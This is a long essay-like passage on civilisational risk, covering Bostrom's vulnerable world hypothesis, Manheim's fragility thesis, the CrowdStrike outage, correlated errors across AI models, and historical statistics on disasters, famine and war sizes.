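In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and the world was heading for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. Nobody who drove a car or cut down a few trees would intend the outcome or make much difference to it. Each driver would get all the convenience of driving and suffer only a tiny part of the harm.

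Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but causes civilization to collapse if half the world's population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of them, which fits how little most people give to global charity. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them instead of 1 per cent, this would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures.

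A safe first strike and much worse global warming could each devastate civilization without anyone acting maliciously. The easy bomb is dangerous because, once enough people have it, some of them will have the rare motive to use it. The other two dangers come from fear of attack and a liking for cheap energy. Those motives are common, and better screening for dangerous individuals would do nothing about them.

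Bostrom points out a flaw in the climate example. Carbon dioxide was far more abundant in the distant past, so complex life might never have evolved on a planet that sensitive to it. He suggests imagining a synthetic gas instead, such as the chlorofluorocarbons that industry used in the twentieth century, which are powerful greenhouse gases. But governments agreed to phase those out under the Montreal Protocol because they were destroying the ozone layer. This is evidence that states can sometimes solve such a problem without leaving the default condition, at least when substitutes are affordable.

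### A surprising physics accident

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed the result.

The designers of the thermonuclear bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 miscalculated its yield. They expected 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure. He adds that he is glad the physicists made their mistake about the lithium and not about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

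Bostrom imagines a world in which the Manhattan Project's scientists were wrong to conclude that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He does not think this would be purely an accident, because rivalry would have been partly to blame. The project's leaders feared a German bomb, and might have gone ahead even if they had known of a 1 per cent chance of ending all life. In a true Type-0 vulnerability, even people who cooperated perfectly would go ahead, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the risks.

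His clearer example is a particle accelerator that unexpectedly sets off a reaction that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible. But when the calculated chance is that small, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. This type of risk is the least worrying of the four in practice, since few experiments create conditions that have never occurred in nature.

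### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls the most extreme version of the easy bomb a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive, easy-to-follow procedure with which an individual or small group of ordinary education and resources could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some if science and technology continue under existing institutions.

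In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) explains why he no longer assumes that the laws of physics and a civilization's general level of technology settle whether recipes for ruin exist. Whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends a great deal on people's immune systems, which depend on accidents of history, so the same pathogen could be a recipe for ruin in one population and do little harm in another.

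The order of invention matters for the same reason. An effective missile shield would change the world much more if it came before several countries had long-range nuclear missiles than if it came after. Defences can also make a dangerous technology tolerable without changing the technology itself. Nielsen gives the example of fire. Matches are still dangerous, but they rarely burn down a city because of fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and other fire safety measures, on which Americans spent more than $300 billion a year as of 2014.

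People might not be able to protect themselves in this way against every recipe. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technologies exist. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the earth's surface is logically possible, though he does not think it plausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of self-replicating machines that spread uncontrollably, since something similar has happened in the history of life. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to avoid discovering it or to keep people from using it.

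Many people find the idea far-fetched, and Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show why this is weak evidence against it. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so an intense enough spark could start a fire that spread across the sands. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they learned enough chemistry, after which anyone could start such a fire.

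Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. He said he was speaking as an expert in explosives, but the bomb depended on a part of physics he didn't know.

Nielsen finds that people's opinions on recipes for ruin tend to follow their training. He suspects that many economists dismiss such recipes because economists have a weaker sense than physicists or chemists of how much untapped potential matter holds. This may be true, but it does not show which group is right, since physicists may be just as bad at judging how quickly markets and governments respond to a new danger.

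### Can evidence count against the hypothesis?

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is that a dangerous level of technology lies somewhere ahead, which seems hard to disprove because no number of harmless inventions can rule it out. A catastrophe could confirm the hypothesis, but too late for the confirmation to be of much use.

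Another difficulty is that the word "sufficiently" makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Suppose that people invented something terrible and survived through new treaties and stricter policing. A defender could say that they had left the default condition just far enough. Bostrom's informal version is stricter, since it calls for "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented" measures, but people could still argue about what counts as extraordinary.

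The hypothesis still has content. The claim that a large asteroid will one day hit the earth unless people deflect it has the same form, and it is well supported. But because of that form, the useful evidence concerns narrower questions, such as whether a particular kind of weapon is getting cheaper, or whether the defences against it are improving faster.

Does it count against the hypothesis that nobody has drawn a black ball yet? It does, but how much depends on how rare black balls would be. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that the urn contains no black balls and that it contains a certain proportion of them, and who then sees a thousand draws without one:

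| Supposed share of black balls | Chance of a thousand draws without one | Probability, after those draws, that the urn contains them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 49.8% |

A clean record is therefore strong evidence against common black balls but almost no evidence against rare ones. It also weakens Bostrom's remark that humanity has "just been lucky", because people needed no luck to avoid black balls if they are rare or do not exist.

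The calculation assumes that the draws are random, which makes the record look more reassuring than it is. Simple inventions tend to come first, so a thousand early draws may be weak evidence about later ones. Someone doing the same calculation in 1930 would have found no weapon that could destroy a city in a single strike, fifteen years before the atomic bomb. The record also cannot include a fatal draw, because nobody would be here to count it.

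A related argument is that anything so easy would already have happened by chance. People have used it to dismiss the idea of a form of water that would turn the oceans solid, since nature would surely have produced it in billions of years. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point, but argues that natural processes arrange molecules at random, and there are so many possible arrangements that almost none have occurred. Someone who understood water well would know which arrangements to try.

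Nielsen now thinks that people should stop asking whether the hypothesis is true and ask how vulnerable the world is. He writes that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks that by 2026 bioengineering had made it possible for smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. Asking how vulnerable the world is makes the idea easier to test, because people could measure vulnerability and find that it has fallen.

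### Deutsch's objection to the urn

Deutsch thinks the urn is a bad model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black balls left. He also said that knowledge has turned asteroids from a threat of extinction into a matter of "higher taxation".

The same reasoning applies to inventions. An engineered virus might ruin a society that could not make vaccines but be only a nuisance to one that could make them in a week. The colour of a ball would then depend on what else people knew when they drew it. Nielsen makes a very similar point about immunity and missile shields, although he finds the vulnerable world hypothesis much more plausible than Deutsch does.

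Deutsch acknowledged that this is not a law of nature and that the next ball could be black, but he denied that anyone had a sound argument that it would be. He also doubted that people could end civilization today even if they tried, since a nuclear war would leave survivors who would resolve never to fight another. That does not answer Bostrom, because a war could reach his threshold while leaving billions of people alive.

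Bostrom acknowledged from the start that the urn model has limits. He suggests giving the balls different textures, so that people have some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it, and tying some balls together, so that one invention brings others with it. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of people competing for money, fame and citations. Deutsch's objection still improves the model, because none of these changes lets a ball change colour.

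But new knowledge can make a discovery more dangerous as well as safer. Uranium was harmless to a society that could not enrich it. Bostrom worries about laser enrichment, because making bomb material with less energy or in a smaller factory would remove one of the main obstacles to building a bomb. Deutsch made a similar point in a 2023 conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He said that a country now needs a much smaller share of its wealth to make nuclear weapons than in 1944, and that the share will keep shrinking. He also said that nobody has yet worked out how to spread Enlightenment values to bad actors, and that "we will have to eventually, otherwise we're doomed". Meanwhile, he thinks, nuclear weapons in the hands of Enlightenment countries give the world decades to do it.

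The question is then whether new knowledge makes the remaining balls lighter or darker on balance, and how fast. Nielsen is pessimistic about the speed, because defence against a new threat often needs a coordinated response from a whole society, and institutions move more slowly than technology. Deutsch could fairly reply that knowledge has protected people very well so far. His objection refutes the simple argument that anyone who keeps drawing must eventually draw a black ball, but the hypothesis survives it, because Bostrom's definition does not involve an urn and a single dominant recipe would be enough to make it true.

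### Why Bostrom would not stop progress

Bostrom argues against stopping invention altogether. Because he counts ideas and institutions as technology, a complete stop would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, of the kind he calls permanent stagnation.

He does think people should avoid a few especially dangerous lines of work, such as laser enrichment, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for easier access to bomb material. More generally, he recommends differential technological development, so that protective technologies arrive before the dangers they protect against, or as soon after them as possible. This could help even if people were bound to invent everything eventually. If a new technology created some risk every month until a defence was ready,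 delaying the technology by even a month, without delaying the defence, would reduce the total risk.

Scientists sometimes say that if they do not develop a technology, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that their work presumably makes the discovery happen at least a little sooner, since otherwise they would be wasting their time.

People disagree about how much choice they have over which technologies get invented. In the conversation with Deutsch, Pinker wondered whether anyone would have built the atomic bomb without the war against the Nazis, and pointed out that nobody has launched a Manhattan Project to make tsunamis or control the weather. Deutsch thought that few possible histories would contain microchips, vaccines and moon landings but no weapons of mass destruction. Nielsen takes a middle position, that early and basic inventions may be more or less inevitable, but the number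 of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them, so their choices make a real difference to which ones they get.

If destruction remains easier than defence even for a technologically mature civilization, Bostrom does not expect good choices about research to be enough. He thinks only much stronger policing and global governance would then offer general protection. He accepts that both could help a tyranny entrench itself, and he does not say whether they would be worth that risk.

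## Dependence on shared systems as a source of fragility

Some writers on the fragility side worry about disasters that nobody intends and no single invention causes, which stronger policing would do little to prevent. Firms and governments trying to cut costs tend to reduce the spare stock, staff and capacity that would carry them through a failure. They also come to rely on the same few suppliers. Each supplier may be very good, but when one fails, it disrupts everyone who depends on it at the same time.

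### Manheim's fragile world

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* adds fragility as a fifth type of vulnerability to the four in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. In terms of Bostrom's urn, white and grey balls can do the damage by accumulating, even if no black ball is drawn. Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to occur.

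Part of the reasoning is arithmetic. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* has an independent chance *F*ᵢ of failing in a given year, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

If a system has ten parts, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 10 per cent. With a hundred such parts, it is about 63 per cent.

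Manheim gives the example of farming. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and a farmer who lost a horse could often borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, special computer chips and remote servers. If the servers go down, a dairy farmer may not know what feed to order, and the neighbours can't help because they use the same servers.

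Manheim's remedies also differ from Bostrom's. Watching for dangerous people does nothing about this kind of fragility, though Manheim thinks restrictions on technology and better global governance might help. He mainly recommends more research on technologies that make systems resilient and a deliberate search for weak points.

Manheim also says his hypothesis would fail if robustness starts to take priority over efficiency in every critical system, such as food or transport, if resources become so abundant that spare capacity is easy to maintain, or if weak points become easy to find. Computer networks already look like a counterexample, since engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. He replies that this design protects them only against the failures the engineers expected.

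The word "indefinitely" makes the hypothesis look stronger than it is. Given unlimited time, almost any shock is nearly certain to happen, whether the world is robust or fragile. The important question is whether smaller and smaller shocks would be enough to cause collapse. Manheim gives reasons to expect this, but no measurements.

One of Manheim's reasons conflicts with Wildavsky's view that people become safer by correcting small failures. An earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim 2018), argues that firms can correct them too well. Once failures are rare, no shock prompts a thorough review, and engineers keep building on top of the hidden weakness. When it finally gives way, the last safe version may be four or five steps back, and nobody can return to it. Manheim calls this a "complexity overhang". The hypothesis is plausible but hard to test, because it means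 a long run without failures counts as a bad sign.

Even then, Manheim thought some self-sufficient group would probably survive a near-total collapse of food supplies, unless desperate people fought over what was left.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow had worked out how such failures spread. He described two properties of dangerous systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack, so people have no time to step in.

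Perrow thought that serious accidents were rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear reactors, so he called these accidents normal. By contrast, a university is complex, but most of its problems can wait, and a dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how dams fail. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow that was cooling it.

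Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, since each one adds complexity and can fail. He wanted to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons but keep and improve most other risky technologies, including air travel. Wildavsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same accident.

Later experience partly supports each of them. More reactor accidents followed, as Perrow expected. But he also classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and flying has become far safer since 1984. His theory explains why accidents happen in these systems much better than it predicts how often they happen.

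### The Charles Mallory

Progress can also remove a protection that people did not know they had. *A fault in our design*, Colin Dickey's essay in the magazine Aeon, describes the Charles Mallory, a fast new ship that reached Honolulu from San Francisco on 10 February 1853 after only 13 days at sea, with smallpox on board. Hawaii was so remote that the disease had died out on slower ships before they arrived, so the islands had never had it.

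Dickey writes that the smallpox epidemic killed a fifth of Hawaii's population, which is probably too high. The US National Library of Medicine's timeline entry *1853* gives more than 5,000 deaths. According to the Punahou Bulletin, epidemics in 1848 and 1849 had killed about 10,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, which would have left fewer than about 90,000. That would put the smallpox toll at roughly 6 or 7 per cent.

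Slow ships had not kept Hawaii safe from disease in general, either. Whooping cough and measles killed about 22,000 people there between 1832 and 1836. Faster ships brought one more disease to islands that had already caught several through contact with the outside world.

Dickey's other main example, a solar storm, is stronger. In 1859 the largest storm on record lit up the sky as far south as Honolulu and disturbed some telegraph wires. A similar storm today could destroy the large transformers that power grids depend on, and a 2008 report by the US National Research Council estimated that recovery might take four to ten years. Although technology has reduced the threat from asteroids, it has increased the threat from solar storms by making people depend on electricity for almost everything.

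### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that large organizations install on their computers to detect attacks, and it often sends out small files of new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 input fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months, because the test rules and the first real ones accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value.

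On 19 July 2024 a new rule required the 21st input. The program tried to read this missing value, and Windows crashed. The software that checked new rules had approved this one because it wrongly assumed that all 21 inputs would be there.

CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Technicians had to repair each computer by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

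In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues checked over the internet whether the systems of 2,232 American hospitals were responding. They found disruptions at 759 hospitals (34 per cent). Most services came back within six hours, but about 8 per cent were out for more than two days. The affected services included fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. The researchers did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

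Much of this fits Perrow's account of accidents. The update reached everyone at once, two parts of the system were mismatched in a way nobody had noticed, and the product at fault was a safety device. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. It sent the detection rules to everyone immediately because they were meant to catch new attacks quickly.

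The recovery fits the robustness view better. Engineers found and corrected the cause, and CrowdStrike began releasing rules in stages and gave customers more control over them. The outage fell far short of a collapse, and Mac and Linux computers kept running.

### Many users, few models

AI models could become shared systems of the same kind. If thousands of banks, hospitals and software firms use three or four models, an outage at one AI company will stop work at many of them. An attacker who learns how to fool one model can use the same trick against every customer that relies on it, much as a flaw in a common encryption method would expose everyone who used it. Relying on a few AI companies may also concentrate political power, which is a separate danger.

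Shared errors may be harder to notice than outages. If every bank misjudges a loan in the same way, comparing their decisions will not reveal the mistake. Researchers call reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop.

Independence matters because the checkers' chances of missing a fault multiply. If three checkers each miss 5 per cent of faults, independently, all three will miss only one fault in 8,000. If they always make the same mistakes, they will miss one in 20. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this a central worry about software security, arguing that checks work because they fail separately and lose much of their value if one family of models writes, defends and tests the software.

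*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

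Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as machines. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independence looks like, and on which models and questions one includes. The size of Kim's effect is therefore debatable. The finding about accuracy is more worrying, since buyers prefer the most accurate models.

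*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. In the original, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. The new study used 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial test, and the researchers ran each of these programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when the expected number was 115 if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that encloses them.

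Redundancy still helped a lot. When three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two or more shared.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. But the method exaggerates how much the models have in common. It subtracts the same outcome from every forecast on a question, so two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, though the sample was small enough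 that the study could have missed a modest effect.

### When connection protects people

Dickey accepts that technology has mostly made people safer, and connection is one of the reasons. A failed harvest can cause famine in an isolated valley, but a railway lets people there buy food from elsewhere. Smallpox vaccine had existed for half a century by 1853, and fast ships could carry it too. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus, and companies on other continents began designing vaccines from it within days.

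A hypothetical example shows how a shared system can bring both benefits and dangers. Ten regions each lose their harvest one year in ten, independently of one another. They can all import food through the same port, which closes one year in a hundred.

| Arrangement | Chance in a year that a given region goes hungry | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Local farms, no trade | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
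| Local farms and one port | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| One port, no farms | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two ports, no farms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Opening the port makes everyone safer. The danger comes later, when people give up their farms because imported food is cheaper. Each region is still ten times safer than it was in isolation, but a food shortage now hits all of them at once.

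People can regain much of the lost safety with a second port, but the two ports must fail independently, and that can be hard to check. Manheim reports that car makers had tried to protect themselves against shortages, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

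### When the market pays for slack

Firms readily pay for redundancy when failures are common and they bear the losses themselves. Companies that store data keep several copies because disks fail often and customers would leave if their files disappeared.

Competition can also reward a firm for using a different system from its rivals. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, one employer can gain by finding good people whom the algorithm overlooks. They accept that firms may each rationally choose a shared algorithm that leaves them all worse off, but cite a theoretical result that this can at most halve the total benefit. In their simulations, a single algorithm that pooled many independent estimates chose better candidates than separate algorithms did.

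Hedden and Raghavan's argument is a good reply to the claim that monoculture is always harmful, but it applies mainly to hiring. Two firms cannot hire the same person, so even firms that rank applicants identically must make different choices. Nothing similar prevents a thousand hospitals from making the same mistake at the same time, and Hedden and Raghavan leave medical cases to later work.

The market does worse at preventing failures when most of the loss falls on other people. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that would cost it $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. Preventing this is worth up to $10 million a year to the company but up to $210 million to society as a whole. Manheim makes the same point in general terms, arguing that resilience is a public good because the worst that can happen to a firm is its own collapse, however much the rest of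 the economy loses.

Failures are rare, which gives firms less reason to keep spare capacity. A manager who pays for it through ten years without a failure looks wasteful beside a rival who doesn't. And if all the rivals fail together, customers have nowhere else to go, so each firm loses less than it would by failing alone.

Some protection against AI failures is cheap enough that firms will probably buy it. A contract with a second AI company covers an outage at the first, and the voting experiment suggests that it would catch some errors too. For mistakes that all the leading models share, firms need a more expensive backup, such as staff who can still do the work. Insurers have a reason to ask for such a backup, because a single shared error could bring in claims from all their customers at once. They could also refuse to cover shared errors, in which case governments would have to decide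 whether hospitals, banks and power companies must keep a backup anyway.

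## What the historical record can and cannot show

Insurers usually price a risk by counting past losses, and they have long records for storms, floods and earthquakes. Writers on progress rely heavily on similar records. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a large share of humanity, people have to use other evidence, such as the sizes of past wars, the age of the human species and the judgement of forecasters.

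### Deaths from disasters

Most long-run figures come from EM-DAT, a disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium. The website Our World in Data converts its death counts into rates. According to the site's *Natural Disasters*, the global death rate has fallen by more than 90 per cent in a century. The number of deaths has also fallen, even though the population has quadrupled. Gresser (2023), in *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century*, gives yearly averages of 524,000 deaths in the 1920s, 99,000 in the 1970s and 45,000 in the 2010s.

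A cyclone killed more than 300,000 people in Bangladesh in 1970, and another killed 140,000 in 1991. In 2020 Amphan, one of the strongest storms on record in the Bay of Bengal, killed 26 there. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* (2024), by Hannah Ritchie, divides disaster risk into the hazard, the number of people exposed to it and their vulnerability. Climate change has probably made the hazards worse, and far more people now live in their path, so Ritchie credits the fall in deaths to lower vulnerability, which came from better forecasts, stronger buildings and more money. She warns that deaths could rise again if investment in protection slows while the climate warms.

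Nearly all of the global decline in disaster deaths since the 1920s comes from drought. In Gresser's figures, drought caused 472,400 of the 524,000 yearly deaths in the 1920s, but only about 2,000 of the 45,000 in the 2010s. Other disasters killed about 52,000 people a year in the 1920s and 43,000 in the 2010s. Because the world's population grew from two billion to more than seven billion, the death rate from these disasters still fell by about three-quarters, from 2.6 to 0.6 per 100,000. That is a large improvement, but considerably smaller than the headline figure. Most of the remaining decline comes from a reduction in famine, which depends on politics as well as technology.

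The early records are also poor. The Louvain centre began collecting data in 1973 and had to reconstruct what came before, so it found mainly the disasters large enough to enter the history books. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* explains that EM-DAT now labels everything before 2000 "Historic" and urges caution about trends that include it. These gaps probably don't exaggerate the fall in deaths that supports the robustness view, since counting the missing early deaths would make the fall steeper. Heat deaths, however, are still undercounted. More than half of the heatwaves in the database come from just nine countries, and doctors seldom record heat as the cause when it kills someone with heart disease.

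The definitions matter more for the dispute with Bostrom. Our World in Data's *Global natural disaster death rates* (2026) covers earthquakes, volcanoes, weather and drought, but leaves out wars, industrial accidents and epidemics, including the 1918 influenza and Covid.

### Famine

According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, "great famines", those that kill more than 100,000 people, caused about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than nine million between 1970 and 2022. About five began in each decade before 1950 and about four in each decade since, so great famines have become much less deadly without becoming much rarer.

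Better transport explains part of this. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) compares two famines in northern China that followed similar weather. The one in the 1870s killed between 9 and 13 million people, while the one in the 1920s killed about half a million, largely because relief could reach the area quickly by then. This is the kind of general protection Crawford and Wildavsky describe.

But the worst famine in the foundation's record came later still, also in China. About 30 million people died between 1959 and 1961 during the Great Leap Forward, the government's campaign to collectivize farming and speed up industrialization. That is nearly a quarter of all famine deaths between 1870 and 1970. China had more technology than in the 1920s, but it also had a government strong enough to take grain from starving villages. Our World in Data notes the paradox that famine disappeared from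 most of the world in the same century that produced some of the worst famines ever recorded, many of them caused by wars and totalitarian governments.

The decline in famine deaths may not last. The World Peace Foundation finds that famine killed as many people in the latest five years of its data as it did from 1990 to 2000. Estimates for single famines are also very uncertain, and those for North Korea in the 1990s differ by millions. Even so, Our World in Data finds the same long-run decline whether it uses high or low estimates.

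### Vulnerability to extreme weather

A falling death toll could mean that people are better protected or that fewer storms hit crowded places. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, tried to separate these explanations using 16,412 floods, storms, droughts, cold spells and heatwaves between 1980 and 2016 from a database kept by the insurer Munich Re. They drew a circle around the centre of each event, with a radius of 50, 100, 200 or 400 kilometres, and estimated the population and economic output inside it that year. They then divided deaths by population to get a mortality rate, and damage by output to get a loss rate.

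Between the 1980s and the decade from 2007 to 2016, the mortality rate fell by a factor of about 6.5 and the loss rate by a factor of nearly five, averaged over all the hazards, radii and income groups. Both rates declined at every radius and in both richer and poorer countries. Poorer countries improved faster, but their mortality rate was still 4.4 times that of richer countries in the later decade. The benefit of extra income shrank as incomes rose. This supports Wildavsky's "richer is safer" for poor countries, and also his critics' doubt that a little more wealth makes much difference in rich ones.

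Heatwaves were the exception, with higher death rates in richer countries. Formetta and Feyen attribute this to poor reporting in poorer countries, which probably explains most of it. But a heatwave in Europe in 2003 killed 68,312 people and one in Russia in 2010 killed 56,000, together 15 per cent of all the deaths in the study.

The method also hides events of that size. For each year and type of hazard, Formetta and Feyen used the median rate, which describes a typical disaster and hardly changes when one disaster is a hundred times worse than usual. If Munich Re now records more small events than it did in the 1980s, that alone could lower the median. The study is good evidence that ordinary bad weather has become less deadly, but it provides little evidence about the worst cases.

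### The sizes of wars

War is the main human-made catastrophe with a long record. In the middle of the twentieth century the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. In a power law the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to

*x*^−α,

where α is a constant. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Richardson's model fitted well. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, α was 1.53, which means that a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare.

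Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed, and Clauset uses people's heights to show how strange it is. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass a great many tiny ones and might wrongly conclude that there were no giants left.

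Something similar could be true of the "long peace", the period since 1945 in which the great powers have mostly avoided fighting one another. Clauset counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter by size. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated thousands of histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. Sixty-two per cent of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

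Clauset's 2018 paper also estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even if no large war had broken out after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. His model also gives a 43 per cent chance, over any hundred years, of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Russia's war against Ukraine, which began in its present form in 2022, is far above his threshold for a large war.

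*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the first century, each with more than 3,000 deaths, including civil wars and mass killings by dictators. Wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, with very wide variation. If such wars come at random, a little more than half of all sixty-year periods will pass without one.

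They also argue that the average death toll of past wars understates the danger, because the worst possible war probably hasn't happened yet. Death tolls in their data vary so much that a standard fit gives an infinite average, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. They therefore fitted a curve with that limit and calculated what they call the "shadow mean". For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. The shadow mean is reliable only if the curve also fits wars bigger than any on record. It changed little when they removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, which matters because historians' estimates for ancient wars are often little more than guesses.

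### Pinker's contrary case

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) makes the best-known argument that war has declined. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the states of western Europe have stopped fighting one another after centuries of war. Deaths in war fell from about 22 per 100,000 people in 1950 to about one in 2016. Pinker also proposes causes, including trade, democracy and international organizations, so his case does not rest only on the length of the peace.

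Taleb criticized Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* for ignoring fat tails. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied that the book's chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by a dozen on the fat-tailed distribution of war sizes. He had also written in the book that a far deadlier war was extremely unlikely but not astronomically so.

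Some of the disagreement is about whether to divide war deaths by population. Clauset doesn't divide battle deaths this way, because he argues that doing so would assume that a war in Yemen becomes more violent if Canada's population doubles. That is a fair objection when studying whether the causes of war have changed. But someone who wants to know their own chance of dying in a war needs the rate per person, which has clearly fallen.

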